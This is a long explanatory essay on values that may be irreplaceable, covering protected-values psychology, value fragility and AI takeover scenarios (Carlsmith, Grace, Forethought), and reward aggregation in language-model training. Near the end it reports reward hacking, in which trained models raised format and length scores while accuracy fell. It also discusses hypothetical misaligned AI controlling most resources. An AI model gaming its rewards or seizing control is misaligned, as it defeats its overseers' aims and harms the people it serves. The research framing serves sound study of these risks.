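People who accept ordinary small risks may already be committed to accepting some larger ones. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) assume that a chance of a small improvement can compensate for a risk of a small loss. From this and some further assumptions about consistency, they prove that a chance of a small improvement can also compensate for some risk of a huge loss. They find it harder to say what we should conclude from this result.

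But a person can put a life above any number of headaches and still have sensible attitudes to risk. For example, a death could count as a loss of 10, the first headache as a loss of ½, the second as ¼ and so on, so that all the headaches in the world add up to less than 1. A death is then worse than any number of headaches, but a one-in-100-million chance of a death is a loss of only 0.0000001. That is much less than the ½ for the first headache, so driving to the pharmacy to treat it is worth the risk.

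This has an awkward result when the headaches belong to different people. If 23 people already had headaches that nobody could treat, the 24th person's headache would count for less than the risk of the drive, even though it hurts just as much as the first person's. With a slower decline, the same problem would arise at a larger number of people. Declining value is more natural within a single life, where the thousandth identical pleasure may add less than the first. Limited compensation within one life therefore seems more defensible than a rule that any number of small harms to different people matters less than one large harm.

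### When there is no exchange rate

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that for some choices there is no fact about whether a gain makes up for a loss, contrary to what we have assumed so far. A person might find that neither a career in law nor one as a clarinettist is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary at the law firm would make law the better choice. But the higher salary may well not make law better, in which case the careers are not equal, even though neither is better.

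Raz thinks that refusing to compare some things with money is part of valuing them. Many people who would accept a job that kept them away from their spouse for a month would be insulted if a stranger offered them the same sum just to stay away. They would refuse because they think friendship and marriage are not the kind of thing one sells, so their refusal doesn't mean that a month with their spouse is worth more than any amount of money.

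Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that many such cases are still comparable. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary bad painter. We can imagine a series of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang doubts that one small improvement could take us from a painter who is comparable with Mozart to one who isn't. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Like the argument against superiority, hers rejects a sudden break in a series of small steps.

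Incomparability is different from non-substitutability, as a simple model shows. Suppose a town has 100 units each of woodland and culture, and the value of x units of woodland and y units of culture is wx + (1 − w)y, where w is the weight on woodland. For any fixed weight, the two are perfect substitutes. But suppose the only fact about w is that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and one state is better than another only if it is better for every weight in that range.

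If the town loses all its woodland, a gain of less than 43 units of culture leaves it worse off, and a gain of more than 233 units leaves it better off. A gain in between leaves it neither better off, worse off, nor equally well off. A proxy that produced such a result would not have compensated the town for its loss, but we couldn't call the result a catastrophe, because it isn't worse than the starting point.

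Both conditions can hold at once. If every function in the range had a σ of ½, then under all of them no amount of culture could make up for a fall in woodland from 100 units to less than 30. For a fall to between 30 and 70 units, compensation would be possible under some functions but not others. So if people can't say how much culture would make up for the loss of a wood, it doesn't follow that no amount would.

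### Refusing to trade

Many people say they have values that no amount of anything else could make up for. In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call a value protected if people resist trading it off against other values, especially economic ones. They propose that protected values are absolute rules about actions, not judgements about consequences. If so, we should expect people who hold them to care little about how much harm an action does, and to feel bound by the rule even when breaking it would not change the outcome.

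*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) gives the example of people with a protected value for forests. They say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect the share price or the forests. They also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Neither answer makes much sense as an estimate of how much forest the world needs.

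Protected values are common. Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students, asking whether each of 13 actions could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, 57 per cent of the answers were no. The share was 90 per cent for a company dumping trash in a river and 58 per cent for cutting down an old-growth forest, but 28 per cent for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins.

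If such values are rules about conduct, people should object more to causing harm than to letting it happen. Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), found this pattern in three experiments. In a typical question, opening a dam would wipe out two species of fish downstream but save twenty others. Someone who cared only about how many species survive would open it. A person who refuses may be following a rule against destroying species, but her refusal doesn't show that nothing can make up for the loss of one, since more species die out if the dam stays closed.

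Tanner and Medin, in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (2004), found that protected values more often went with a duty to act than with a ban on acting. People with strong protected values also gave the same answers however the researchers described the outcomes, while the description easily swayed people with few such values. This consistency counts against the view that protected values are only careless talk.

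Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react when someone else considers such an exchange. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. This is a taboo tradeoff, because it sets a life against money. In another version, which the researchers called a tragic tradeoff, the administrator had to choose between two children who both needed a transplant.

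Participants thought better of the administrator if he took a long time over the tragic choice, but worse of him if he took a long time over the taboo one, even if he then decided to save the boy. They apparently objected to his considering the exchange at all. This shows that there is a social rule against openly weighing lives against money, but it doesn't show what equipment is worth, and better equipment might save several children. Tetlock reported in 2003 that people objected less when decision makers could explain that the money would serve other moral aims.

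Economists meet the same refusals when they ask what people would pay to protect nature. Clive Spash and Nick Hanley (1995) surveyed students and members of the public about preserving biodiversity. They classed about a quarter of respondents as having lexicographic preferences, meaning that these people would not accept any loss of biodiversity in exchange for other goods. These respondents typically refused to name a sum or offered nothing, and explained that plants and animals have a right to protection whatever the cost.

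A person who put wildlife before everything else would offer all she could spare, so an offer of nothing makes more sense as a protest against the question. She may think she shouldn't have to pay for damage other people caused, or that wildlife isn't the sort of thing that has a price. In a later survey, Hanley and Milne (1996) found that nearly everyone agreed wildlife has a right to protection, but only about half still did if it meant giving up money or jobs, and the number fell further as the sacrifice grew.

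Offering money can even make an exchange less acceptable. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israelis and Palestinians about peace deals that required concessions such as giving up land or the right of refugees to return. Among those who regarded the issue as sacred, adding a material benefit increased opposition to the deal, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced it. A CES utility function cannot describe this at any elasticity of substitution, because extra money never lowers utility in such a function.

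### How firm are the refusals?

Baron and Leshner tested whether people had thought their refusals through. After the 50 students had answered, the interviewer asked them to imagine benefits great enough to make each forbidden action acceptable. They could do so for 53 per cent of their protected values but withdrew only about 10 per cent of them.

In a later experiment, Baron and Leshner asked participants for counterexamples to half of their answers and used the other half as a control. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent among the answers they challenged, but hardly changed among the others, rising from 46 to 47 per cent. Thinking of an exception to one absolute claim did not lead people to doubt their others.

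Participants who started with a protected value thought of 33 counterexamples, and 20 of these were like-for-like trades, such as some species for a larger number of species. Only nine were trades of one kind of good for another, such as species for human lives. A like-for-like trade conflicts with an absolute rule against destroying species, but it isn't evidence that anything else can replace species. The experiment therefore weakens the case for absolute rules more than the case for non-substitutable values.

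Small probabilities have a larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether a regulator should approve a new genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits ranged from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the possible harms from occasional stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when its benefit was certain, separating the cases in which they had a protected value, meaning they had called the wheat acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even if it did none.

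| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Even people who had ruled out any harm often accepted a very small chance of it. Perhaps they treated one in ten million as zero, but a further experiment also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. Approval fell as the amount rose, about as much for protected values as for others. The amount should not have mattered to people with absolute rules. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held".

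How much people care about quantity also depends on how researchers ask. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) found that people with protected values paid less attention to quantity than other people did when tested with one method, as in earlier research, but more when tested with another. Someone who cares deeply about fish may refuse to sacrifice any of them and still care very much how many survive.

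However, about a third of the values in the controlled experiment remained protected even after the challenge. In another experiment, Baron and Leshner let people choose milder answers, such as that an action is generally wrong but allows exceptions. Participants still said in 38 per cent of cases that they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable. When two protected values came into conflict, 23 per cent of responses were that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 per cent for other values. Some people may keep their absolute values by assuming that they will never have to choose between them.

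### What people accept for a risk of death

Nearly everyone takes small risks with their own life for money or convenience, even though most people would say that no amount of money is worth a life. They drive to work, and some take dangerous jobs because the pay is better. Economists have compared wages in safer and riskier jobs, and their estimates for the United States cluster around $10 million per statistical life. At that value, a worker accepts an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying for about $1,000. Ten thousand such workers would together receive $10 million, and on average one of them would die.

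These figures are imperfect because workers may not know the risks, and those with few choices may accept dangerous work for little extra pay. Still, if life had strict priority over money in people's preferences, they would refuse to cross the street to collect any sum, because crossing carries some risk of death. People accept such risks too widely for life to have that priority.

But it doesn't follow that anyone would agree to certain death for $10 million. Suppose a woman has $1 million to spend over her life and doesn't care what happens after she dies. Let being alive with w million dollars be worth 9w/(9w + 1), and let death be worth 0. Her life is now worth 0.9, and extra money can bring that closer to 1 but never all the way. The table compares the payment she would need to accept a single risk of death with the payment we would predict by scaling up from small risks.

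| Risk of death | Payment she needs | Prediction at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $111,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 9% | $9 million | $900,000 |
| 10% or more | no amount | $1 million or more |

A person might take small risks of death for money as if she would sell her life for $10 million, yet refuse a one-in-ten chance of death no matter how much she was offered. She would refuse because money can only improve her life so much, even though she doesn't regard her life as infinitely valuable and has no special rule against trading it.

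Baron and Leshner suggest that researchers could get around protected values by asking about small amounts of harm and extrapolating to larger ones, but this could go badly wrong. Someone who designed an objective from her everyday choices might set the price of a life at $10 million in every situation. An optimizer with that objective would take large risks with people's lives if it could create great wealth by doing so.

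### Which meaning of "non-substitutable" survives?

Strict priority, on which the smallest amount of one good outweighs any amount of another, has the least support. People who risk their lives for money don't give life strict priority over money, and many people with protected values abandon strict priority when the probability of harm is small enough. The weaker kind of lexical superiority can survive both the chain of small steps and the objection from risk, but only if the inferior good has a limited total value or if we accept a sudden break somewhere. If the total value is limited, the implications for a proxy depend on how low the limit is.

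Limited compensation therefore fits the evidence best. It explains why Griffin's fifty good years could be better than any number of dull ones, and why someone might take a small risk for $1,000 but refuse a large one no matter how much they were offered. This evidence doesn't provide an estimate of σ, and the estimates from the tree experiment and the payment surveys conflict on whether it is below 1.

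The case for thresholds rests mainly on arguments about justice. Nussbaum gives good reasons for a government to treat every shortfall as a wrong that having plenty of something else doesn't make up for. Where the thresholds lie is a separate question, and for bodily needs the answer depends partly on biology. Protected values are weak evidence for thresholds, because people often state them without any particular quantity in mind.

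Some values may also be essential, so that a life or a society entirely without them would be worth nothing. Staying alive is the clearest candidate, since no payment could compensate someone for dying if she cared only about her own life. But some parents have knowingly died to save their children, so for them, saving a child could make up for losing their own life.

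## Does a future that lacks one value lose most of its worth?

Friendship and freedom may each be essential to a good life, but that alone doesn't show that an AI system with slightly wrong values would destroy either of them. In his 2009 essay on the fragility of value, Yudkowsky imagined minds that lacked boredom or consciousness altogether. People who have since taken up his claim have asked whether a realistic error would remove a value so completely, and how much of the future's worth would remain if it did.

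### Learned values and learned faces

Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) compares the errors in such examples to forgetting the nostrils when describing a face in words. A machine-learning system trained on many photographs doesn't make that mistake. The faces it generates are imperfect, but most look very much like faces. Grace expects that a system trained on many examples of human flourishing would similarly come much closer to it than a written list. She adds that even the list might be quite good if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it instead of one writer spending an hour.

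Today's language models can readily explain why a future without variety would be bad, which supports her guess about what machines can learn. But the comparison with faces has a weakness, because an image generator produces a typical face, while an optimizer looks for the highest-scoring state. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, with no other constraint, they often get noise instead of a recognizable object. A system could therefore recognize flourishing in ordinary cases and still give its highest score to something terrible, like the value functions Cross and colleagues constructed.

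Grace also questions the assumption that an AI system would take over suddenly and keep its values forever. If AI instead gains influence gradually and people can still modify it, the outcome depends on how fast they correct its errors compared with how fast its influence grows. She points out that corporations and political processes already pursue aims that differ from broad human values, and that laws and social pressure partly restrain them. She finds this alarming, but she isn't sure that imperfect AI would be worse. She suggests that by the time AI's values became permanent, they might be good enough to produce "a wondrous utopia", though not the best one possible.

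The shopping example shows how much it can matter when a proxy is corrected. Completely optimizing the proxy 0.51x + 0.49y destroyed all value. Suppose instead that the assistant starts with 5 units of each good and can move only one unit of money per week from food to music. If the music lover checks after one week, she still has 98 per cent of the best utility and can change the proxy. After four weeks she has 60 per cent, and after five she has none.

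Fragility therefore depends on more than human values themselves. One reply to Grace describes it as the sensitivity of the outcome's worth to some change in the goals of whoever shapes the future, given how those goals affect the world. Two people can agree about what is valuable and still disagree about whether it is fragile, because one imagines a single system maximizing a fixed function and the other imagines many systems that people keep adjusting. They may also have different errors in mind, such as forgetting consciousness or slightly overrating music, and there is no agreed measure of how large each error is. Two descriptions of a good future that seem nearly the same to a person may be very different in the terms a machine uses.

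### Small differences and extreme optimization

Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) extends the idea to any two agents whose values differ slightly after reflection. He calls value fragile if a future that one agent optimizes intensely would usually be worth very little to the other.

Carlsmith separates the claim that value is fragile from the claim that people with slightly different outlooks would still disagree after careful reflection. Suppose one sister cares most about happiness and the other about achievement. If reflection led them to agree completely, neither would have anything to fear from the other's ideal future, however fragile value is. Even if they still disagreed a little, each might find the other's ideal future wonderful. They have reason to dread each other's plans only if some disagreement survives and small disagreements are ruinous. Carlsmith expects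 that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various other people would choose after reflection were pretty great by his own standards.

People with slightly different values usually want the same things in ordinary life. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences both want to cure malaria. But a powerful optimizer searches a much larger set of possibilities, and the outcome that maximizes pleasure may have little in common with the one that best satisfies preferences. The strongest version of the argument is that we can infer nothing about a state's true value from its having the highest possible score on a slightly wrong value function, so we should expect it to be no better than a random arrangement of matter.

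Carlsmith doesn't think this argument or examples like Yudkowsky's can establish when value is fragile. The shopping example supports his caution, because it shows that some small errors stay small however strong the optimizer is. Fully optimizing a Cobb–Douglas proxy with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, when the true weights were equal, still gave 98 per cent of the best utility.

He also worries that the standard example of a dangerous AI, which turns everything into paperclips, makes fragility look more plausible than it is. Even mild pursuit of paperclips produces little that people value, but a desire for paperclips is more than slightly different from human values. Such an AI also has only one goal, wants more of the same thing without limit, and cares equally about all future times, and an intelligent system need not have any of these features.

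Carlsmith describes an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. Its concept of honesty might, for example, allow it to leave out an upsetting detail. When it helps with a recipe or a tax return, it behaves just like an honest assistant. If it redesigned all the world's news to fit its concept of honesty as closely as possible, the difference could be enormous. Carlsmith thinks that slightly wrong concepts can do great harm only if they are pursued to some extreme, but that nobody knows how extreme.

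Some values aren't fragile. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a world full of them. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would lose little in a world of paperclips or rocks, because neither suffers.

### A product of many factors

*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that a future could lose most of its potential value without anyone in it complaining. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, nature thrives, bargaining has replaced war, and hardly anyone suffers.

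Moorhouse and MacAskill then list ways in which even this future might fall short. Its people might own digital minds and treat them much worse than they should. The population might be far too small or, on other theories of population ethics, too large. A different society might fill the universe with machines in permanent bliss but without knowledge or friendship. If knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, that society would lose almost all the value it could have had, but if only pleasure matters, a rich and varied civilization might be the one that falls short. Often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. They add that serious moral errors have been normal throughout history, and that the suffering of farmed animals today may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

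Moorhouse and MacAskill explain how one flaw could do so much damage by suggesting that the value of the future may be a product of fairly independent factors. Lowering one factor from 0.9 to 0.1 would then remove eight ninths of the total, so the flaw would do more harm the better everything else is. If the factors were added instead, the same drop would do the same harm whatever the others were.

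Their toy model scores a future by multiplying five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average score is about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. They treat the future at the top one in a thousand as the best feasible one, and it scores about 0.48. They call a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. The table compares multiplication with three other ways of combining the same factors.

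| Value of the future | σ | Median future, as a share of the best feasible | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the factors | infinite | 58% | 69% |
| Fifth root of the product | 1 | 46% | 41% |
| Smallest factor | 0 | 17% | 10% |
| Product | 1 | 2% | 1.6% |

The product and its fifth root both have a σ of 1 and rank all futures in the same order, yet mostly great futures are about 26 times as common with the fifth root. They are also more common than with the product when only the smallest factor counts, although that rule allows no substitution. So the rarity of great futures in the model comes largely from the scale used to measure value, and much less from how well one factor can make up for another.

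On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A future is worth 0.3 if a guarantee of it is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who measures value by multiplying scores must therefore be willing to risk extinction for a small chance of the best feasible future, as in the earlier example with six scores.

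Their comparison with individual lives gives limited support. They describe people who have nearly everything, such as good relationships and material comfort, but suffer from chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that these people's wellbeing might be much closer to the median than to that of the best lives. This is a reason to think that the parts of a good life are complements. But a median life is usually well worth living, so one severe flaw need not bring wellbeing close to zero.

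Value can also look like a sum or a product depending on what we count as a factor. Total utilitarianism adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so a gain in one life can make up for an equal loss in another. But the same total equals the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing. If either factor is close to zero, so is the total, unless the other is enormous.

The model also assumes that the factors are independent and that each is equally likely to go well or badly. If all five factors always had the same score, perhaps because wiser societies do better on all of them, 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great when the scores are multiplied. If prosperity guaranteed a perfect score on four factors and left one to chance, half of futures would be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that great futures would be easy to reach if abundance automatically removed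 moral flaws, but they argue that many of the flaws on their list would persist in a rich and contented society.

Extreme fragility would also make the future harder to improve. In the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, one reader objected that if many factors multiply together, fixing one leaves plenty of others wrong. A tenfold improvement from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the future's potential achieves almost nothing compared with protecting a society that would otherwise get everything right. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. Securing one factor completely doubles the average value of the product, which rises from about 3 to 6 per cent if there are five factors but starts at less than one part in 10³⁰ if there are a hundred. He added that people might be able to improve all the factors together.

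### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if it makes mostly great futures very unlikely, say below 1 per cent, in a world where people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcome. They call a view easygoing if it makes such futures likely. They consider only views that can compare any two gambles and satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, which rules out strict lexical priority and Raz's claim that some options have no exchange rate.

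The most important fussy views are linear, which means that doubling the resources doubles the value people can create. Our galaxy is one of about 20 billion that humanity could eventually affect. On a linear view, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Linear views also require people to use nearly all those resources in almost exactly the right way if the best uses are far better than the rest. Suppose one use in ten is at least 10 times as efficient at creating value as the worst, one in a hundred at least 100 times, and so on up to one in 10,000. Only two uses in 10,000 would then be at least half as efficient as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such differences are likely, partly because some experiences seem so much better than others. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would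 often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating.

Most futures can fall short of the best one even if no value is irreplaceable. On a linear view, for example, extra happiness in one galaxy fully makes up for an equal loss in another, and most futures fall short because they are small or inefficient.

Other views put an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, the limit makes little practical difference, because the universe is probably so large that humanity can add only a tiny amount to its value. A billionaire may care less about each extra dollar than a poor person does, but she values two more dollars almost exactly twice as much as one. Similarly, this view is nearly linear over the range people can affect, so it is fussy.

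A limit on value helps more if it applies to the difference that humanity makes and is low enough to approach. Suppose s flourishing star systems have a value of s/(s + 1). One system then has half of the maximum value, nine have 90 per cent, and billions more add less than 10 percentage points.

Such a view may still be fussy, depending on how it treats bad things. It might apply the formula to the good and bad star systems separately, then subtract the bad result from the good one. A single system full of misery would then cancel half the maximum value, even if 10²² others were flourishing, and nine would cancel 90 per cent. Or it might subtract the number of bad systems from the number of good ones first, then apply the formula to the difference. The future could then be almost perfect even if 49 per cent of its star systems were full of misery.

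Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a view is probably easygoing only if it sets a low limit on the difference humanity can make and subtracts bads from goods before applying that limit. They find this combination implausible. On such a view, a future with a million good systems and a million bad ones would be no better than extinction, but nine more good systems would raise it to 90 per cent of the maximum. If badness has no limit, or a very high one, extinction may also be the better choice, since a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. And because only humanity's contribution counts, the view can imply that an option is worse even when it gives the universe as a whole a better chance of reaching every level of goodness.

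One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population increases. One extra happy galaxy would then barely change the total, which avoids the sudden jump. MacAskill agreed but thought the other problems remained. He noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind.

Linear views also have strange consequences, which weakens this argument by elimination. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. People who reject that gamble have a reason to doubt linearity, just as the problem of nine extra star systems is a reason to doubt the easygoing view.

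People who are unsure which view is correct need a way to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with one linear view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. A plain average gives 0.53, which would make common-sense utopia a mostly great future. But averaging this way treats the difference between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think fairer comparisons give the linear view more influence, which would make great futures rare again. They don't regard any method as settled.

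### When a small share is enough

If value has a low limit, an optimizer could take nearly all resources and still leave people with nearly all they want. Carlsmith notes that an agent might get 99 per cent of its possible utility from a very small amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. If human values are like this, even an essential value could take few resources to protect. Friendship, for example, may be necessary for a good future, but friends need very little matter and energy.

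Suppose an AI controls 10²² star systems and values each one it keeps at 1. It also cares slightly about people, who value having s star systems at s/(s + 1), and it values satisfying them completely at 10,000. The AI does best by its own standards if it gives people 99 star systems, because it would lose more value than it gained by giving up another. People then get 99 per cent of the maximum value by their own standards, and the AI gives up about one part in 10²⁰ of its resources.

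But the concern must be large enough to affect what the AI does. If the AI placed a value below 1 on completely satisfying people, it would leave them with nothing. Similarly, Carlsmith points out that a person might wish every ant well but never act on it, because other aims always matter more to her.

Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, argues that a selfish individual can already live fairly well on a tiny fraction of the world's resources. The rest of the world is millions or billions of times more powerful than he is and has very different aims, but laws, moral norms and respect for other people usually keep it from killing him and taking his property. Barnett hopes that misaligned AI systems would treat humans in the same way. The comparison is encouraging only if those systems would have some reason to maintain such laws and norms, since people show restraint today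 in large part because they need each other's cooperation.

On a linear view of value, leaving people a small share of the universe also wouldn't be enough. If an AI left them one solar system and filled the rest of the universe with a single repeated experience, those people could still have variety, friendship and freedom. Someone who thinks value has a low upper limit might conclude that almost nothing was missing, but on a linear view, almost all of the opportunity to create value would have been wasted.

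### Reaching a narrow target

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that great futures might be likely even if they are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. It compares them to aircraft, which are common because engineers design them to fly, even though few arrangements of metal can. Most people with power might come to agree on what is good and want to pursue it. If only some did, they might still get what they wanted through bargaining.

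The essay gives reasons to doubt that moral agreement will be widespread. People with different moral views already agree that health and wealth are important, but partly because these help with almost any goal. That agreement may disappear as technology makes it possible to design lives for maximum pleasure or maximum achievement. Small differences in values would then matter more, just as two people walking in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Even two people who both wanted as much pleasure as possible could disagree about which experiences, and which kinds of mind, produce the most. People might also learn what morality requires and not want to do it.

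Bargaining looks more promising. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia and another wants as much happiness as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also use the same resources together. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom might create beings who have both.

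Such deals are harder when both sides have linear views and very specific aims. Two religions that want the universe to worship different gods can't easily compromise, although either could strike a good bargain with environmentalists. Somebody with enough power to bargain must also hold the correct moral view. Carlsmith is unsure that many powerful agents would help if none of them shared our values. A universe divided into paperclips, staples and thumbtacks would be no better for us than one with only paperclips.

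Threats are another danger. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. On views that weigh bad things heavily, the suffering could outweigh everything good even if people carried out only a small share of such threats. If society can prevent them, then according to the essay, compromise would probably produce mostly great futures on all the main views except the linear ones.

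MacAskill has changed his estimates because of these arguments. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later moved closer to 10 per cent and then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. These are personal judgements, not results of the product model.

### Compared with what?

All these percentages compare a future with the best one humanity could achieve. On a linear view, a future worth 1 per cent of the best contains as much value as 200 million galaxies in ideal condition. That is vastly better than the present world, which has flourishing lives on only one planet. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that many futures that fall short by their standard would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". Forethought's series argues that people should try to improve such futures as well as prevent disasters,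 and that could be right even if those futures are not catastrophes.

Even when value is a product, a future that neglects one factor can be much better than the present. Suppose each of the five factors scores 0.3 today, and in the future four rise to 0.9 while the other falls to 0.03. The product rises from 0.0024 to 0.0197, about eight times as much, although that is only 4 per cent of the best feasible value in the toy model. The future is worse than the present only if the neglected factor falls below about 0.0037.

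This conclusion depends on σ but not on anyone's attitude to gambles, because it only requires ranking futures. If σ is ½, the present world scores 0.3 on the equal-weight CES function and the future scores only 0.13. The tenfold fall in one factor outweighs the threefold rise in each of the other four, and even raising those four to 1 would leave people worse off than they are today.

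## How should an objective be built if some values may be irreplaceable?

In the last example, a future that raised four factors and neglected the fifth was worse than the present when σ was ½. A system that added up the five scores would still choose it, because the sum rises from 1.5 to 3.63. An obvious remedy is to combine the scores in a way that penalizes imbalance.

### Replacing the sum

Developers who train language models often score several qualities at once and add up the scores. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent trained on a weighted sum that rewarded answers for being correct, well-sourced, cheap to produce and non-repetitive. The agent improved on the last three, but its answers became less accurate. According to the book, training improves whatever is easiest to improve, which is rarely correctness.

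Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 25.8 to 9.0 per cent. A wrong answer with the right format and length earned 2 points, while a correct answer with neither earned 1.

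The sum ranked the best answers highest, since only a correct answer could earn all 3 points. But the model learned the two easy parts first, and by then it gave so few correct answers that training had little to reinforce. Multiplying the scores would give wrong answers a score of zero, but could make learning even harder. The model answered each problem eight times and learned from the differences between the eight scores. If each answer has a 9 per cent chance of being correct, all eight are wrong 47 per cent of the time, and all eight products are then zero, which leaves no differences to learn from.

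Yuan and colleagues still summed the rewards but changed the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that were low, unstable or no longer improving. The table shows their results for one small model, scored out of 100 and averaged over three sets of problems. The last two columns show the three scores combined in other ways.

| Training | Correct answers | Format | Length | Plain average | Geometric mean | CES, σ = ½ |
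|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 26 | 56 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
| Fixed equal weights | 38 | 94 | 94 | 75 | 69 | 63 |
| Changing weights | 61 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 67 | 66 |

The model trained with fixed weights got worse at mathematics, yet it has the highest plain average and geometric mean. Only the CES function with σ = ½ ranks the model trained with changing weights above it. The plain average would do the same if correct answers had slightly more than half of the total weight. So a lower σ partly made up for bad weights here, but better weights would have addressed the problem directly.

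In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrowed a solution from economics. They trained a small model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. In the version that worked best, a harmlessness score r becomes ln(r + 1) if it is above zero and 2r if it is below. Without this transformation, an answer with 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness would tie with an answer that had 1 for each, but with it the first totals 1 and the second 1.69.

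A larger language model compared the new model's answers with those of a model given ordinary training. Excluding ties, it judged the new model's answers more harmless 75 per cent of the time and more helpful 52 per cent of the time. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. When the researchers removed the extra penalty for scores below zero, the new model became much less helpful because it often avoided the question.

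The transformation is named after the Inada conditions, under which the first units of a good are extremely valuable. But this version only gives harm more weight, without making harmlessness essential. It subtracts 2 points for each point of harm, so 20 extra points of helpfulness make up for a harmlessness score of −10.

Maximizing a weighted sum can eliminate one attribute completely, even when the weights are exactly right. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for designing drug molecules with language models, avoids sums because the best available combinations of properties often lie on a curve that bends inwards. Suppose two properties x and y must satisfy √x + √y ≤ 2. A balanced molecule has 1 of each, and an extreme one has 4 of one and none of the other. Maximizing the sum selects the extreme molecule, while maximizing the geometric mean selects the balanced one. If the true value were the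 sum, the balanced molecule would have only half the value of the extreme one.

The most cautious rule is to score a state by its worst attribute, but this makes the objective very sensitive to measurement error. If ten attributes are equally good and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest measurement will be about 1.5 points too low on average. The system would then spend its effort on whichever attribute happened to get the lowest measurement.

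Designers can also choose a rule between these extremes. *Projection Optimization* (2025) combines a language model's rewards with the CES formula, for any exponent up to 1. It notes that under the usual approach, developers would have to retrain the whole model every time they changed the exponent, and it proposes a method that avoids this.

Another use of pessimism is to combine several reward models that all try to measure the same thing. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the rule

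combined reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. If two reward models give an answer 4 and 0, the combined reward is 1.8 when β is 10 and 0.7 when β is 1. It approaches the average, 2, as β grows and the minimum, 0, as β shrinks. The rule is therefore most cautious when the language model is freest to change.

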